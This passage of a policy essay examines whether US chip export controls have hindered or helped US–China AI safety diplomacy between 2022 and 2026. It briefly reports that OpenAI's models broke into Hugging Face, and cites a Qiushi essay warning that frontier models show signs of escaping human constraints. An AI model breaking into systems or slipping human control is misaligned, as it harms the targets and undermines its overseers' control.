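The US often wanted wider controls than its allies did. CoCom aimed to restrict goods with military uses while letting other trade continue, but a strong civilian economy also supports an army. During the 1970s, American officials shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how behind them. A Pentagon task force argued that even ordinary commercial computers should be controlled, because using them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the US pressed its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers.

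When allies refused to cooperate, the US sometimes tried to apply its own rules to their companies. In 1982 Reagan extended sanctions to European firms that used American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

The current controls have widened too, from chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 to rented computing in 2026. Lind and Mastanduno expect more friction with allies than under CoCom. European and Asian allies have more trade with China to lose than the US does, and less at stake in the military rivalry. During the Cold War, many Western European governments feared a Soviet invasion of their own territory.

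Chip controls require cooperation from only a few governments, an advantage CoCom lacked. Lind and Mastanduno accept that semiconductors offer close to ideal conditions for this kind of pressure. They worry mainly that targets adapt and coalitions weaken over time. That matters less to people who, like Amodei, expect the critical period for AI to last only a few years. If progress is slower, the US may have to hold its coalition together for decades, as it tried to do with CoCom.

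## The record of talks between the US and China

The US negotiated arms limits with Moscow while CoCom restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Since 2022 it has again combined export controls with diplomacy, this time with Beijing. The dates of the controls and the talks allow a rough test of two opposed claims. Critics argue that denying China chips and describing AI as a race to be won make Beijing less willing to cooperate on safety. Anthropic claims nearly the reverse, writing that prospects for productive engagement "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

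If the critics are right, cancelled meetings or weaker commitments should follow new controls. If Anthropic is right, commitments should get stronger as the American lead grows.

| Date | Controls and retaliation | Talks and statements |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | US tightens chip controls | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety; Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
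| May 2024 | US withdraws some licences to supply Huawei | First government talks on AI, in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | US restricts memory chips; China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| April–May 2025 | US stops sales of Nvidia's H20; China requires licences for rare-earth exports | Trade talks in Geneva |
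| September–November 2025 | US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries; China widens its rare-earth controls; both then back down | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea |
| January–May 2026 | US considers H200 sales case by case | Trump visits Beijing |
| September 2026 | Both sides extend their trade truce | Xi visits Washington; both governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| October–November 2026 | US tells civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, then restricts remote access to chips | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

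New controls have not stopped the two governments from meeting. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that controls prevent talks. A more plausible version is that the same meetings would have achieved more if Washington had not restricted the chip trade, and the fact that they took place does not test this.

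### Commitments in writing

The US and China held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, co-led the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Each government published its own account of the talks. The two sides did not hold a second round before the Biden administration left office.

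That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a fairly easy promise to make, since neither government had said it wanted to let a machine make that decision, and neither agreed to let the other verify compliance.

In September 2026 US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in the US. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments'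 texts, which are nearly identical. The main differences are that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology and schedules the next exchange "by November" instead of "in November".

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

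An incident channel could reduce one danger of the security dilemma. If American models broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a state attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But two months after the announcement, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

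Holding the AI talks within the trade mechanism gives them regular meetings and the attention of senior officials, but disputes over tariffs or minerals may interrupt them more easily.

### What an American official said about Shenzhen

The broadest commitment so far is known only from an American official's description of a conversation. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

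If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but how far is unclear because he described it in two ways. He first said it covered "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

The Chinese account does not confirm the agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which quotes Xi as calling for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI always to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Xinhua's report also does not mention any session of the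 AI dialogue, although Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. He had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

These omissions don't prove that Bessent was wrong, because both governments leave awkward subjects out of their summaries. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries would cut some tariffs, but the White House fact sheet did not mention tariffs, as Fortune (2026) noted. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* adds that the fact sheet also left out Taiwan, which was reportedly prominent in the private talks. Still, a commitment that only one government describes is much weaker than one that both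 publish, because the other government can deny it without breaking its word.

Trump and Xi also disagreed publicly at Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global AI regulation and Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both positions allow a narrow bilateral agreement, but Trump's makes a wider one unlikely while he is in office.

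### Chips and minerals in the same bargain

Anthropic expects a large lead in AI to give the US leverage over China, including in trade. The trade disputes of 2025 show that China also has leverage. In April, as the US moved to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, China, which supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, began to require licences to export several of them. These metals are used in the magnets of electric cars and guided missiles.

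In a second round that autumn, the US extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list, and China widened its rare-earth controls less than two weeks later. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the US announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) that China would effectively eliminate those controls. In return, the US made several concessions, including delaying the blacklist extension until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

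The US had a large lead in compute throughout the talks, but it still postponed an export control to secure a supply of minerals. A country's bargaining power therefore depends on everything it can withhold from the other, and AI is only part of that. The deal also gave Beijing evidence that retaliation works.

Critics can instead read the record as evidence that easing controls improves relations, because the warmer diplomacy of 2026 came after Washington had put off one control and relaxed another by allowing case-by-case sales of the H200. However, access to the H200 is unlikely to have been the main reason for the improvement, because China has shown little interest in buying it. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to buy the chip, and that the US commerce secretary's remarks suggested none had been sold. In November Bessent still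 described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

### How China has responded

Chinese leaders have presented their proposals for governing AI partly as an alternative to American controls. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the US tightened its chip rules. The initiative called for cooperation on safety. It also opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

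The Trump administration had released its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. Graylin writes that neither plan mentions the other country, but the American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. This strengthens his point, since the US was planning to contest the institutions through which China wanted to cooperate.

In the two months after the Washington summit, Beijing protested against two American measures. When the US ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI in October 2026, China's commerce ministry replied that China gives equal weight to development and security (廖, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Beijing objected more strongly to the US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. The foreign ministry called it economic coercion that went against the two sides' "common understandings"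 (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi, and promised countermeasures if the US insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

It isn't clear which understanding the rule was supposed to have broken. None of the eight agreements on Xinhua's September list concerns chips, so the ministries were probably appealing to the general promise of a "constructive" relationship. The commerce ministry's threat was conditional. At least in public, Beijing kept its protest about chips apart from its request for cooperation. Neither ministry's statement mentioned suspending the AI dialogue, and two days later Xi asked Trump for more coordination on AI safety.

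The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had taken a similar position before the summit. At a dinner where Bessent also spoke, he urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme and to manage their differences properly, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026).

Chinese warnings about AI itself have become more serious. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

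A sceptic could reply that a country that is behind has good reason to ask for restraint, whatever it believes about the danger. That may explain some of what Chinese officials say to foreign audiences, but it less convincingly explains an essay in Qiushi, which the Party publishes mainly for its own members. Still, the essay is not a policy, and China has not offered to limit its own most advanced AI work.

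### The argument that controls cost cooperation

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in 2025, makes the strongest version of the critics' case. It argues that US policy has blocked progress towards an international regime for AI safety, because no worldwide rules can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. It also warns that closed development would leave even American allies unable to tell how close the leading companies were to AGI. Amodei said in 2017 that a race between the US and China could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes, and the article argues that this risk has become more pressing since he began to advocate winning the race.

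The article is right that Chinese participation is needed, but "blocked" is too strong. The article describes progress after the controls began. The UK started the Bletchley process in 2023, several countries founded AI safety institutes, and China presented its own network of safety organisations at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The dialogue and the incident channel came later. None of this amounts to an international regime, but some cooperation has clearly been possible.

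The article also argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, so controls justified by military danger mostly hurt civilian developers. Anthropic says that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both could be right about the companies' main business, since a developer can focus on civilian products while an army uses its model. But the model's use matters more for export controls than the developer's intentions.

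That disagreement affects Graylin's proposal to narrow the controls to military uses and to threats such as biological, nuclear and cyber weapons. He thinks the US could then open channels on safety with much less resistance. "Every diplomatic channel closed over chips," he writes, is "a safety conversation not happening". But a narrow rule is hard to write for chips with both civilian and military uses. Graylin concedes that controls serve legitimate security purposes, and that in a direct conflict they might give the US time to adapt at home, coordinate with allies and strengthen defences. On that point he agrees with advocates of a defensive lead, though he considers such a conflict unlikely.

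Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, make a theoretical case for cooperation. They note that one person's use of a model doesn't use it up, since anyone can download and run DeepSeek's. They therefore reject the picture of two countries racing for a prize that only one can have. They instead compare AI development to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both outcomes are stable, but sharing the stag is better for everyone. In AI, the stag includes preventing dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one country overestimates the threat from the other.

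The comparison works well for accidents, which both countries want to avoid, but less well for the disputed parts of the relationship. Chips are scarce, so one sold to a Chinese company is unavailable to an American one, and only one side can have military superiority at a time. Graylin allows for this by treating the commercial contest as a repeated stag hunt and the security contest as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He thinks more communication would improve both. If he is right, safety talks can succeed while the dispute over chips continues, as supporters of the controls also say.

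Supporters also argue that lifting the controls would not restore the earlier relationship, because China's main chip programmes, such as Made in China 2025, predate the controls. But critics claim that the controls made Chinese officials less willing to share information about dangerous models, and the age of the programmes is little evidence either way on that point.

### The argument that a lead makes cooperation easier

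Anthropic expects an American lead in AI to bring influence over Chinese safety practices, and its claim depends on that influence. The company cites no past case in which such a lead produced a Chinese concession.

One event in 2026 supports the defensive-lead argument. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The shock could plausibly have made Beijing more eager to talk, and the AI dialogue began within six months of the announcement.

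The longer record is less favourable to the argument. Graylin estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models was once 12 to 14 months and had fallen to two or three by spring 2026. Most other estimates are somewhat higher, but few analysts doubt that the gap shrank. If a larger lead produced better cooperation, the firmest commitments should date from the earlier period. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, when it was further behind, but the incident channel came in 2026, after the gap had narrowed.

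Anthropic could answer that the American lead in compute has been growing, by its own estimate, and that the number of meetings is a poor measure of influence. Both replies are reasonable, but there is still little evidence for or against the claim, because the US and China have made few commitments on AI and none has yet been seriously tested.

The claim also leaves out how a lead affects the country that holds it. In September 2026 Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This fits Goldstein and Salib's argument about a truce, since a country that expects to win has less to gain from limits. A larger lead might therefore make Washington less interested in offering terms, even as it makes Beijing more willing to accept them.

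Bessent saw no conflict between leading and cooperating. In the interview in which he described the military agreement, he also made the defensive-lead argument, saying that American developers had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials may not have believed both the argument and the offer of cooperation.

### Why the dates cannot settle the cause

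Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted talks at least as clearly as disputes over chips have. In August 2022, two months before the first broad chip controls, China cancelled several military channels and suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Someone who looked only at the dates of the chip rules could easily blame them for the bad relations in either period.

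Trade and domestic politics were also changing. The second Trump administration replaced the Biden administration eight months after Geneva, so the lack of a second round may reflect the change of administration more than any Chinese decision. In 2026 tariffs and farm purchases gave both leaders reasons unrelated to AI to stay friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thought a farm deal could help Trump at home after his party's midterm losses. That same month Jensen Huang abruptly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and Bessent spoke of differences with Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Any of these pressures could have affected the timing or content of the remote-access rule.

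AI also became more alarming. The Washington agreement followed the Hugging Face break-in and weeks of calls for stricter regulation in the US. A shared fear of accidents could explain the new channel even if export controls and the size of the American lead played no part.

The record may also understate how much controls harm talks, because governments choose when to announce controls and may hold back the ones most likely to wreck a negotiation, as the US did with its rule on subsidiaries. The remote-access rule is a partial exception, since the US issued it three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

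Coming events may provide better evidence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Congress could ban Blackwell sales in the meantime. If China then staffs the incident channel and attends the next AI dialogue, the critics' claim will look weaker. If China suspends the channel and cites the chip rules as the reason, the critics will have their first clear case.
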